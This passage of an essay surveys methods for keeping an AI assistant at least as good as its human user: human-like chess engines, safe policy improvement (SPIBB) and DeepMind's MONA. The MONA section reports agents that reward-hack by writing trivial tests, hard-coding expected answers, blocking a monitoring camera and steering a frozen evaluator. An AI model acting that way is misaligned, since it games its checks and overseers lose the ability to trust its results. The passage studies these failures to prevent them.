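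A penalty of this kind differs from the constraint because it penalizes the program for departing from human choices, whether or not the result is worse than what people would have achieved. It also sets no fixed limit on how much more often than people the program can give an order. Suppose people give an order 1% of the time, and it is worth half a percentage point more of the score than the alternatives, with the other players' behaviour held fixed. With λ at 0.1, the program gives that order about 1% of the time, as people do. With λ at 0.001, it gives it about 60% of the time. A quantilizer that kept the best fifth of human choices could never give it more than 5% of the time, however large the advantage. The list of thirty likely orders is a stricter limit on the program than the penalty is.

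### Later programs, and tests against people

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) ran the missing test against people in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Their program, Allie, learned from 91 million human games to predict the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who would win. It searched further in positions where it predicted a person would think longer. It learned to evaluate positions only from human games, without correction from a chess engine.

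Allie played on Lichess as part of a study of 7,483 games with 2,412 people, whose ratings ran from 1000 to 2600 on a scale that goes from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for the best professionals. With the adaptive search, the average gap between Allie's strength and its opponents' was 49 rating points, which gives the stronger side an expected score of about 57%. This version matched opponents rated 2500, but the version without search was weaker than they were. Allie's designers wanted an even match, so the study shows that search can bring an imitator up to the level of the people it copies, but not how far above them it could go.

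*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, now the best predictor of human moves. Maia-3 matches 57.1% of moves without search, against 55.9% for Allie with search. The same network design, trained for strength instead, added more than 100 rating points to Leela. Whether a program is humanlike or superhuman therefore depends much more on its training target than on its architecture.

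At the highest level, prediction alone is again not enough. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) took the sixteen moves that Maia-3 rated most likely in each position, evaluated only those with the Stockfish engine, and trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using the results. In the fast games Maia-3 was trained on, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1% for players rated above 3000, but only slightly for those rated between 2500 and 2800. The engine's evaluations helped most when Maia-3's first choice lost to a tactic and the human had avoided that move.

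The sixteen candidates included the move actually played 99.7% of the time, even for these elite players. A restriction to humanly plausible moves therefore still allows the best human chess. But Maia-3 generated the list using the players' ratings. A list of sixteen plausible moves for a club player might not include the move a grandmaster would choose, and the club player is the one who needs the assistant. Carlson also measured only prediction, and the group above 3000 had just 105 people.

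### The favourite move of a crowd

The programs described so far improve on imitation by looking ahead. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks that played better than the people they imitated, without any search. The training data contained only the moves and results of Lichess games by players below a certain rating. Networks trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at roughly 1500.

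The improvement appeared only at low temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a network favours its most likely move. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move with the probability it predicts for the players, and near zero it nearly always plays the most common one.

If 40% of weak players find the right move in a position and the rest split evenly among six different mistakes, a network that chooses each move as often as the players do will be right 40% of the time. A network that always plays their most common move will be right every time. This cancels out individual errors as long as people make different ones.

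Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also proved that the low temperature is necessary in their setting. If several experts each supply an equal share of the examples, an exact copy of the mixture scores the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. Similarly, an assistant that perfectly imitates people in general does worse than any user who is better than average, so it violates the no-worse-than-the-user constraint for that user.

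Lowering the temperature of the network with a limit of 1000 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, mostly through large improvements in a few positions. The network with a limit of 1500 didn't outplay its sources. The players it learned from varied less in their choices, and the researchers think this left too few independent mistakes to cancel. Jacob and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in the Maia networks, where the weakest outplayed the people they imitated and the strongest fell short.

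Voting can't select a good move that nearly everyone rejects. If 60% of players make the same mistake, a network that follows the majority will make it every time. *Transcendence* claims only that the method removes errors, and offers no evidence that such a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. Of the club player's three groups, the method makes her more reliable at the first, adds some of the second from other people's play, and loses any of the third that she might have found by luck.

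### A judge that nobody can corrupt

The rules of chess define winning for all of these programs. Both sides accept the definition of checkmate, and nothing a player believes or types can change whether the king can escape. If an engine plays a move its partner hates, the result will show whether the move was good. The user who is moving her firm's records can rely only on her own forecasts and a checking program that somebody can switch off.

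The rules of chess are also fixed and fully known, so an engine can play out a line in advance and be certain that each move in it is legal. Outside chess, an assistant has to guess how the world will respond, and it may be the assistant rather than the human that has misjudged the situation.

A known goal also makes a rejected move easy to interpret. When the club player turns down a winning sacrifice, she has made a mistake about chess. But a user who turns down a plan to rewrite her database overnight may be making a mistake or expressing a preference, like the driver on the coast road.

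## Algorithms that improve a recorded policy without falling below it

Outside chess, there may be records of what happened when people made a decision, even though there is no rulebook for judging whether it was good. For example, a hospital has files on past treatments, and a company has logs of how its staff handled complaints. Safe policy improvement uses such records to compute a new policy that, with high probability, performs at least as well as the policy that produced them. It is a form of offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of data and can't try anything out before it is deployed.

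The requirement is the no-worse-than-the-user constraint with a different judge. The user's policy becomes the recorded baseline, and the results in the records count instead of her beliefs. Researchers have built algorithms for this version and measured how often they stay above the baseline. The guarantee has the form

Pr[ρ(π, M\*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M\*) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ

- π is the new policy and π_b is the baseline.
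- M\* is the true environment, which the algorithm sees only through the records.
- ρ is the expected total reward of a policy, with later rewards discounted.
- ζ is the tolerated loss. (In Kosoy's formula the same letter stood for the assistant's prior.)
- δ is the tolerated chance that the records mislead the algorithm into a larger loss.

If δ is 5% and many hospitals each run the algorithm on their own files, up to one in twenty may get a policy that performs more than ζ worse than the hospital's own doctors.

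### Comparing two policies in the same possible world

An obvious test, accepting a new policy only if its worst plausible result beats the baseline's best plausible result, can reject harmless improvements. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example. The baseline makes a slightly poor choice at a well-understood step, then the best choice at a step with an uncertain result. It earns 10 if the uncertain step goes well and loses 10 if it goes badly. Correcting the poor choice adds 1 either way, so the new policy earns 11 or loses 9. The test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the correction, although it can't do harm, just as it would reject the baseline compared with itself.

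Petrik and colleagues therefore subtract before they look for the worst case. They choose the policy π that maximises

min over ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ)]

where ξ runs over every version of the environment that is consistent with the data. In the example the difference is 1 in both versions, so the correction passes. Kosoy's inequality also compares assistant and user in each possible world separately, but it averages the shortfalls, while this method looks only at the worst one. The result can't be negative, because the baseline itself is always available and scores zero.

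Sometimes only a random choice guarantees a gain on average. Suppose one alternative adds one point in the first possible world and nothing in the second, and another alternative does the reverse. Neither is certain to help, but choosing between them by coin toss adds half a point on average in either world.

Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues tested an approximation that treats the data on the baseline's actions as exact. In a simulation of a website trying to keep its customers satisfied, a policy computed as if the estimated model were accurate could do much worse than the baseline when data were scarce. The approximation stayed above the baseline's performance by following the baseline's actions wherever the model was poor. It also did best in most cases in a simulation of buying and selling electricity with a battery.

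### Keeping the human's habits where the data run out

The best-known algorithm replaces this search with a count. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call their method SPIBB, after the title. It works as follows:

1. Count how often each action appears in the records of each situation.
2. If an action appears fewer than N times in a situation, keep the baseline's probability of taking it there.
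3. Give all the remaining probability in that situation to the well-documented action with the highest estimated value.
4. Estimate the values again under the new policy, and repeat until nothing changes.

The last step matters because a better choice later in a task can change which earlier choice is best. Laroche and colleagues illustrate one round of the procedure with four actions, two of them rare in the data.

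| Estimated value | Enough data? | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Yes | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | No | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the estimates are right, the baseline scores 2.6 on average and SPIBB scores 3.0. The looser variant, which can take a rare action less often than the baseline but never more often, scores 3.2. This variant lacks the formal guarantee, but it was at least as safe as SPIBB in most of the tests. An algorithm that treated every estimate as reliable would always take the last action, whose estimated score of 4 is based on little data.

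Laroche and colleagues describe SPIBB as asking the baseline for help when it can't tell whether it knows enough. An assistant that shares a keyboard with a human could literally ask for help by delegating to the human, much as Kosoy's delegative learner does.

### A human who does the same thing 98% of the time

Suppose the records contain 1,000 visits to one situation. The human took action *a* in 98% of them and action *b* in 2%, or about 20 visits. If N is 50, the algorithm has to leave *b* at 2%. It assigns the other 98% to the best action with enough data, which can only be *a*, so the new policy is exactly the human's. If N is 10, both actions have enough data, and the algorithm may switch entirely to *b*.

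This collapse can happen even when the human isn't good at the task. In the proof about the optimising user, no policy could beat hers according to her own beliefs. Here *b* might be far better than *a*, and the algorithm copies her only because it can't determine which is better. If *a* succeeds 71% of the time and *b* would succeed 90%, a threshold of 50 leaves the success rate at about 71%.

But a low threshold makes the algorithm more likely to switch by mistake. Suppose *b* really succeeds only 60% of the time. In 20 uses, it still has about a 13% chance of succeeding at least 15 times, which would make it look better than *a* and cause the algorithm to switch. With 50 uses, the chance of this mistake falls to about 5%.

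The algorithm can improve on the human in one situation and copy her in another, and it copies her less as records accumulate. To reach 50 uses of *b*, it needs about 2,500 visits to a situation if the human takes *b* 2% of the time there, and about 50,000 if she takes it 0.1% of the time. If she never takes it, no number of visits is enough. A very consistent human is therefore hard to improve on, even when her habit is bad.

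Once there is enough data on *b*, SPIBB can raise the probability of choosing it from 2% to 100%, because SPIBB relies on recorded results. A quantilizer that kept the best fifth could raise that probability to at most 10%.

Fifty uses are enough to show a large difference in success rates but not to show a rare disaster. If *b* triggers a trap in 1% of uses, there is a 60% chance that 50 uses will include none. It takes about 300 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

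### A budget instead of a threshold

The threshold treats an action with 49 recorded uses as unknown and an action with 50 as known. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced it with a budget. In each situation, the algorithm multiplies the size of each change in an action's probability by the uncertainty of that action's estimate, and the sum can't exceed the budget. The algorithm can therefore make small changes when the evidence is weak and large ones when it is strong.

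Leaving out a constant factor, the uncertainty after *n* uses is 1/√*n*. That is 0.032 for the 980 uses of *a* and 0.224 for the 20 uses of *b*, so moving all 98 percentage points from *a* to *b* would require a budget of 0.98 × (0.032 + 0.224), or about 0.25. A budget of 0.05 allows about a fifth of that move, which raises *b* from 2% to about 22%. With four times as many records, both uncertainties halve and *b* can rise to about 41%. The soft version moves away from imitation gradually, whereas the threshold would have kept *b* at 2% until its fiftieth use.

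Nadjahi and colleagues proved that after a single improvement step, with probability 1 − δ, the policy's loss in any situation is at most the budget times V_max/(1 − γ). V_max is the largest possible total reward, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. For repeated steps they needed an extra assumption, and the bound is weaker. A budget of zero gives a copy of the baseline, as does an infinite N in the original method.

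### How much data the proof requires

For the original method, Laroche and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds with

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · log(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ)) − [ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂)]

where |X| is the number of situations, |A| is the number of actions, and M̂ is the environment as estimated from the records. The first term limits the error in the estimates. The bracket is the improvement that the new policy appears to make. If the apparent improvement is larger than the possible error, ζ is negative, and the formula guarantees a real gain.

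In practice the error term is very large. One of Laroche and colleagues' test environments has 25 situations, four actions, a γ of 0.95 and a largest reward of 1. Reducing the error term to 0.1 with 95% confidence would require an N of about 33 million. They set N at 20 or less in their main comparisons. Every score lies between 0 and 1, and at an N of 20 the error term is about 128, so the bound guarantees nothing.

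This gap is typical of the field. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen note in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) that researchers usually set N by hand because the theory requires too many samples. The evidence that these algorithms stay above the baseline with realistic amounts of data therefore comes from experiments.

### What the experiments found

The environment with 25 situations is a five-by-five grid that a program must cross from one corner to the opposite one, and each move goes in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best possible policy scores 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records for each setting and measured the average score over all runs and over the worst 1%.

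Ordinary offline learning, which treats the estimated model as accurate, beat the baseline on average but often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and one lucky result made such an action look excellent. SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in its worst runs, apart from slight failures with a low N and only ten recorded attempts. A more pessimistic method, which optimizes for the worst environment consistent with the data, did worse than ordinary learning. Its policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, and never headed for the goal.

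When the records came instead from a program that moved at random, ordinary learning became safe after 100 attempts. Such a program tries every action, so none stays rare for long. This supports the point that a consistent human's records are dangerous if an algorithm treats them as reliable and nearly useless if it doesn't.

SPIBB's advantage also depended on the quality of the baseline. In randomly generated environments with 50 situations, ordinary learning was safe and performed better when the baseline was poor, while SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided serious losses in their worst runs. The constraint is therefore most useful when the user is skilled and an assistant has little room to improve on them.

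All these tests gave the algorithm the exact baseline, but nobody can write down the probabilities with which a doctor acts. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes estimated the baseline from the records in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2020). Their harder test was a simulated helicopter with nine ways to apply thrust. It scores −1 if it flies too fast, and otherwise between −1 and 10 depending on where it leaves the area. They trained each method on 1,000 datasets of each size. The baseline averages 2.27. "Worst 1%" is the score that 1% of the trained policies fell below.

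| Method | Beats baseline (3,000 records) | Average | Worst 1% | Beats baseline (10,000 records) | Average | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep learning from rewards | 0.1% | −0.77 | −1.00 | 7.6% | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| Imitation learned from the records | 0.2% | 1.47 | 0.75 | 3.2% | 1.88 | 1.34 |
| SPIBB, exact baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 1.90 | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| Soft SPIBB, exact baseline | 99.0% | 2.99 | 2.31 | 100.0% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
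| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 2.29 | 1.43 | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Soft SPIBB, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 2.48 | 1.71 | 99.6% | 3.30 | 2.47 |

The imitator almost always did worse than the policy it imitated, as Jacob and colleagues' chess network did without search. With 10,000 records, soft SPIBB started from the same poor copy and beat the original policy 99.6% of the time, though an assistant that can delegate doesn't need a copy to start from.

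Simão and colleagues also proved a guarantee for an estimated baseline, with an extra error term that shrinks only as the number of recorded attempts grows, whatever N is. They point out that some such term is unavoidable. Without it, one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to do at least as well as that policy.

This research was motivated by medicine, farming and dialogue systems, where people supervise data collection, but the baselines in its tests were programs. A human may also act on things that the records omit. Suppose a doctor gives treatment *b* only to patients who look strong, and nobody writes down how they look. If 45 of 50 recover, the algorithm may give *b* to everyone, including frail patients whom *b* harms. The proofs assume that the records include everything that affects the result. More data of the same kind wouldn't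 correct the mistake.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research keeps the basic idea but tries to make the algorithm fall back on the baseline less often. Engelen and colleagues pool records from situations that follow the same probabilities. If the same component can fail in three configurations of a robot, 20 recorded uses of an action in each count as 60, enough to pass a threshold of 50. Pooling requires knowing in advance which situations share probabilities. The researchers also discard actions that can't be part of the best policy whatever the unknown probabilities are, a step that needs no data. They report that their techniques cut the data needed by several orders of magnitude with the same guarantee.

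Another weakness of SPIBB is that it assumes the baseline is safe. If the human sometimes takes an action that leads to disaster, and the records contain few examples of it, the algorithm keeps taking that action as often as she did. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield, which removes any action whose worst plausible risk of leading to an unsafe state is too high. Suppose that *a* and *b* each led to disaster in 5% of their recorded uses. With 95% confidence for each risk considered separately, the method's upper bound on the true risk is about 9% for *a* after 980 uses and about 35% for *b* after 20 uses. A shield with a limit of 10% would allow *a* and block *b*.

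The shield can block an action the human takes, so the new policy may differ from hers even where there is too little data to show an improvement. Galesloot and colleagues found that, in most cases across four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies and raised both average and worst-case scores. It needs a list of unsafe states and of the possible transitions between states, so it doesn't protect against unsafe states missing from the list.

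Some new methods still fall back on the entire baseline policy. The algorithm in *SNPL* (2025) searches for a policy that improves one goal without harming several others, and returns the baseline if no candidate passes its safety test. According to *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026), methods still commonly keep a new policy close to actions that the data support, because the estimated values of rare actions rely on extrapolation and the errors can spread as learning continues.

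### If the user's beliefs replaced the records

SPIBB can choose an action that the human thinks is worse if the recorded results favor it. Suppose she prefers *a*, which succeeds 71% of the time, because she thinks *b* succeeds only half the time, but *b* has succeeded in 90% of its recorded uses. With N set to 50, SPIBB may switch to *b* once 50 uses have been recorded.

If the assistant switches to *b* only once she would rate it above *a*, the timing depends on how firmly she holds her initial beliefs. Suppose she is as confident as if she had already seen *b* succeed in 50 cases out of 100, and she updates on the records. She would then approve the switch only after 111 recorded uses. If her opinion had the weight of just two cases, she would approve it after about three, before SPIBB would switch. Her beliefs can therefore restrict the assistant either more or less than the count does.

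An assistant that used a stored copy of her beliefs would never switch to *b*. By those beliefs, always taking *a* succeeds 71% of the time, slightly more often than her own policy, which takes *b* 2% of the time. The constraint would therefore permit the assistant to drop *b* altogether, which would lower her true success rate from 71.4% to 71%, and would forbid the switch to *b* that would raise it to 90%.

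Judging a new policy from the records also requires somebody to have scored the results. In many tasks only the user can do this, so the method still depends on her judgement. *LEASE* (2024) studies a version in which the algorithm learns the reward from a limited number of human preferences between recorded examples, and it seeks a bound on how far the new policy can fall below the old one, measured by the true reward. Such a bound has to allow for errors in both the learned reward and the model of the environment. If someone has manipulated the people who gave the preferences, the preferences in the records are corrupted too.

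Finally, SPIBB needs records of the task. If nobody has attempted something like building a defence against a malign AI, every count is zero, and SPIBB can only leave the task to the user. Kosoy's timeline-driven algorithm could still do better than the user, because it relies on her forecasts of success instead of recorded results.

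## Training on an overseer's foresight: the MONA experiments of 2025

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind also trained AI agents on forecasts. An overseer rates each action by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, and the agent learns from that rating instead of from what happens later. Training gives the agent no reason to look ahead, so the overseer has to do it.

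MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. It deals only with hacks that take several steps, such as switching off a checking program so that later work scores better. It doesn't stop an agent from flattering or misleading the overseer within a single step.

### What each method optimises

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, in each state *s*, the action *a* that maximises

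r(*s*, *a*) + E[sum of all later rewards]

where r is the reward for the action and E is the average over everything that may follow. MONA trains it to maximise

r_I(*s*, *a*) + r_A(*s*, *a*)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

The second formula leaves out later rewards, so an action that prepares a hack gets no credit for the reward the hack eventually brings. The agent learns to take such an action only if it looks useful to the overseer at the time. The overseer doesn't have to detect the hack, as long as the preparation looks odd or pointless compared with ordinary work.

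A step's score can depend on when the overseer judges it. The user moving her firm's records would refuse to let the agent switch off her checking program, but she might be delighted once the error messages had stopped. Kosoy's timeline-driven algorithm scores a step by the later report, while MONA uses the earlier judgement.

Approval must not depend on the action's actual results. Farquhar and colleagues tried having a frozen model, one that training no longer changes, finish the task after each action, and they used its result as the approval. The agent learned to steer the frozen model, and multi-step reward hacking returned.

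### One step better than an expert

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can improve on imitation in an idealised case. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would earn if she took over afterwards. Then r_I + r_A is the total reward for taking that action and letting her finish. Her usual action is always among the options, so the agent's choice scores at least as well as hers at every step. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, the agent's policy then earns at least as much as hers from any starting point.

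In the example without the trap, the user phones the retired engineer only 10% of the time. Her chance of success is 50% if she phones and 30% if she doesn't, so she succeeds 32% of the time overall, and so does an imitator. A quantilizer that keeps the best fifth of her choices phones half the time and succeeds 40% of the time. Because she approves of the call whenever someone suggests it, an agent trained with MONA phones every time and succeeds 50% of the time.

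In this idealised case, MONA satisfies the no-worse-than-the-user constraint. But the theorem requires the overseer's forecasts to be exact, and it measures success by the reward, which MONA's designers don't fully trust.

### An agent that writes its own tests

In the coding experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to solve short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. For each problem, it first wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests between 0 and 1 for validity and correctness, and this score counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. The reward for the code was the share of the ten tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues measured the code's true quality with separate tests not used in training.

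Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step with the later reward for the code. Suppose varied tests score 0.9 and the code passes 60% of them, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the code passes them all. Excluding the length penalty, the totals are 0.69 for the varied tests and 1.08 for the trivial ones, so ordinary learning favours the trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the scores of 0.9 and 0.8, so it favours the varied tests.

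After about 500 training steps, the agent trained in the ordinary way was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it wrote code that always returned a constant. To sort the list, the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten training runs of each method, the MONA agent earned less of the observed reward but did better on the separate tests.

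Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, and asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too. Trivial tests are correct and easy to write, so an overseer who checked only correctness would rate them as highly as varied ones. Lindner replied that MONA wouldn't push the agent towards them. But he thought the main reason was that the model scoring the tests also gave varied tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. His team never tried rewarding correctness alone. The result may therefore depend on the overseer rating the first step of a hack at least slightly below honest work.

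Some agents also wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. This hack takes only one step, so MONA doesn't address it, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage it.

A reader of the blog post *MONA* by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah asked whether the overseer model might do just as well by choosing the actions itself. One of the three replied that the agent's true score rose during training, so it ended up better than the model it started as. This is only indirect evidence about the overseer, because the researchers had instructed the agent to act as a "bad programmer" and hadn't handicapped the overseer in the same way. They gave the agent this instruction because Gemini already solved such problems too well to leave room for improvement. Some of the feedback also came from running the code, which doesn't depend on anyone's foresight. The coding experiment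 therefore shows that an agent can learn a task from forecasts, but not that it can surpass the forecaster.

The team also tested MONA on simulated loan applications, where it again prevented a multi-step hack that ordinary reinforcement learning produced.

### Looking further ahead in a grid world

Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead an agent optimises in a toy four-by-four grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns one point for each box it pushes into the hole, loses 0.01 for each move, and has at most fifty moves. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But the agent can first block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

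If the honest route takes five moves and the hack takes fifteen, the observed rewards are 0.95 and 1.85, respectively. The true measure, which is hidden from the agent, subtracts a point for the second box instead of adding one, so the honest route scores 0.95 and the hack scores −0.15.

The researchers simulated an overseer by working out the best policy that pushes in only one box. A move's approval was this policy's expected reward from the resulting position. A detour towards the camera got lower approval than a move towards the hole, because the one-box policy then needed more moves to finish.

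An agent that optimised only one step ahead never learned the hack. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, agents began to block the camera, first only from starting positions where the hack took few moves, and eventually from all of them. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the researchers could safely use a longer horizon. Outside a toy world, designers wouldn't know how long the shortest hack is, so they would have to guess cautiously.

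The researchers also added random errors to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor judgement. With these errors, a one-step agent often failed the task. A longer horizon made up for the errors because the agent could learn from some of the actual rewards, but when the horizon was too long, the agent learned the hack again. Lindner told Filan that horizons of about five to fifteen steps worked with noisy approval. An agent can therefore outdo a fallible overseer if training also uses some hindsight. However, random errors are fairly harmless, since they rarely favour the exact sequence of moves that a hack requires. Lindner agreed that an overseer with a consistent bias could cause more trouble.

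Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer in this grid world with simple models that learned from examples to tell intended behaviour from hacking. The first two rows below show the original team's results with a neural network, which Heath computed from their released data. The last row shows Heath's best run with a learned overseer.

| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
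|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent never hacked but seldom completed the task. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Longer training could make the agent more competent or bring the hacking back.

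### Strategies that only hindsight can justify

In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer could have foreseen its value. Similarly, MONA could teach the chess engine moves that the club player would approve of but not find herself, but the engine would not learn good moves that she rejects.

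Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback because the reward may be wrong. In Go, as in chess, a strange move that wins is a good move. In a task where people have to guess the right reward, a strange strategy with a high score could be brilliant or a hack, and they may be unable to tell which. MONA gives up both kinds. The researchers didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, when they thought people could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

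Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the loss in performance might be smaller than Move 37 suggests. Lee thought about the move at length, and commentators could see some sense in it once it was on the board. Some opening moves that programs discovered look wrong to people at first, but playing out about ten more moves often shows their merit. Filan proposed training a Go program on the judgements of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner welcomed the idea and expected that MONA could produce clearly superhuman agents, since he often recognises excellent research proposals that he would never have thought of.

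A better-informed overseer can approve more strategies. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help her finish the task herself, which excludes plans she couldn't carry out. An overseer can allow more by judging how useful the action would be if the agent continued, as the overseers in the language-model experiments did. For harder questions, she could commission a research team or open a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. The agent could also explain its action before she rates it, as when the doctor approved treatment B after seeing the test result. But an agent that can explain its actions can also mislead the overseer, which makes single-step hacking easier.

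More foresight can also make the overseer less safe. Traders in a prediction market may notice that an action will lead to a high reward through a hack and bet on it without mentioning the hack. The overseer then approves the action because of the market price. Filan argued that partial understanding is the most dangerous. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff has no reason to approve the steps that lead to it, and one who understands how the payoff comes about will reject them. But an overseer might foresee that a new company structure will be profitable without seeing that the profits depend on misconduct. Lindner agreed that prediction markets could fail in this way, but found it hard to imagine a person who predicted the result well and missed what was wrong with how it came about.

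### Approval without a baseline

MONA's formula doesn't account for what the user would have done alone. The agent takes the action with the highest rating, even if the user would have done better without the agent. With Heath's learned overseer, the agent seldom did what the designers intended, but the method didn't require it to stop. The no-worse-than-the-user constraint would have required it to leave the task to someone who could do it.

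MONA also doesn't limit how much more often the agent makes an overseer's mistake than the overseer does. The user who overrates the commercial conversion tool buys it one time in ten and succeeds 29% of the time. If she approved of the tool as soon as the agent proposed it, the agent would buy it every time and succeed 20% of the time. A constraint judged by her beliefs would also allow this, but quantilization would limit how often it happened.

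MONA has no general guarantee. Optimising further ahead does not always make an agent do better, as Farquhar and colleagues show with an example of two paths. The first gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and the second gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. By similar luck, a short-sighted agent could take the first step of a hack because that step happened to look good, and then be close enough to the reward to exploit it. Lindner told Filan that the team found no assumptions they were happy with that would yield a strong guarantee. An agent could also have goals that its training never rewarded, and pursue them over many steps.

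The overseers in these experiments were either language models or calculations, so the results don't show how well the method would work with human forecasts. Filan guessed that MONA would achieve more than most methods that hold an agent to doing at least as well as a human, and Lindner agreed. Lindner didn't think either MONA or quantilization was clearly better, since designers can make either one more cautious or more ambitious, and wanted somebody to compare them in practice.

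## What imitation gives up: a building assistant in Minecraft

If the constraint reduced an assistant to imitation, users would lose the extra help a better assistant could give. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, measured this kind of loss in Minecraft. They compared an assistant that infers its user's goal and plans how to achieve it with two assistants that imitate people.

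The planning assistant learned by playing an assistance game. In such a game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and share a reward, but only the person knows at the start what earns it. The assistant has to work out her goal from her actions while helping her.

### A house that only the player can see

The player must build a house in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each of which holds air or one of nine kinds of block. She sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game, but the assistant sees only the grid and her actions. At each step, either can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, so the assistant can't keep a list of them, and it never trains on the houses used in the tests.

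An action that brings the grid closer to the blueprint earns a point, and one that takes it further away loses a point. Some help requires little knowledge of the plan. The assistant can dig out the middle of a foundation once the player has outlined it, but it needs to know much more about the plan to add the final decorations.

### How the planning assistant works

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a simulated player. Most of the assistant's early blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. An assistant that does nothing satisfies the constraint, as does one that always delegates. But some versions hindered the simulated player, who completed 70.8% of the house alone and only 62.4% with the worst version. Giving the assistant credit only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that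 such an assistant could gain by preventing the player from building.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and estimates four things:

- which kind of block belongs at each position in the finished house, as a set of probabilities
- what the player will do next
- which actions are promising for the assistant
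- how much reward is still to come.

The assistant then searches through possible continuations. It tries an action, draws a likely response from its model of the player, scores the result against its estimate of the house, and repeats this from the new position. During training, it runs 100 of these simulations per decision, and the network learns to predict the search's choices. The finished network played as well without the search as with it, so the search is needed mainly for training.

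The scoring determines how confident the assistant has to be before it places a block. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that a stone belongs at some position and a 30% chance that the position should stay empty. Placing the stone then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If we ignore what the assistant could learn by waiting, it should place the stone whenever the chance that it belongs there is above 50%.

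The assistant learns to interpret a player's actions by practising with the simulated player, so that player has to be realistic. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced Minecraft player as a helper. A network trained to copy these people completed 71% of a house in twenty minutes, compared with 95% for real people. Adding the search that Jacob and colleagues had used in chess, which stays close to human play, raised the network's figure to 91%.

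They also tried simulated players that only maximised the reward. These finished about 97% of the house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Assistants trained with them were the least helpful to the other simulated players, because an assistant that expects almost perfect building will misread a user who builds less well.

### Copying a builder and copying a helper

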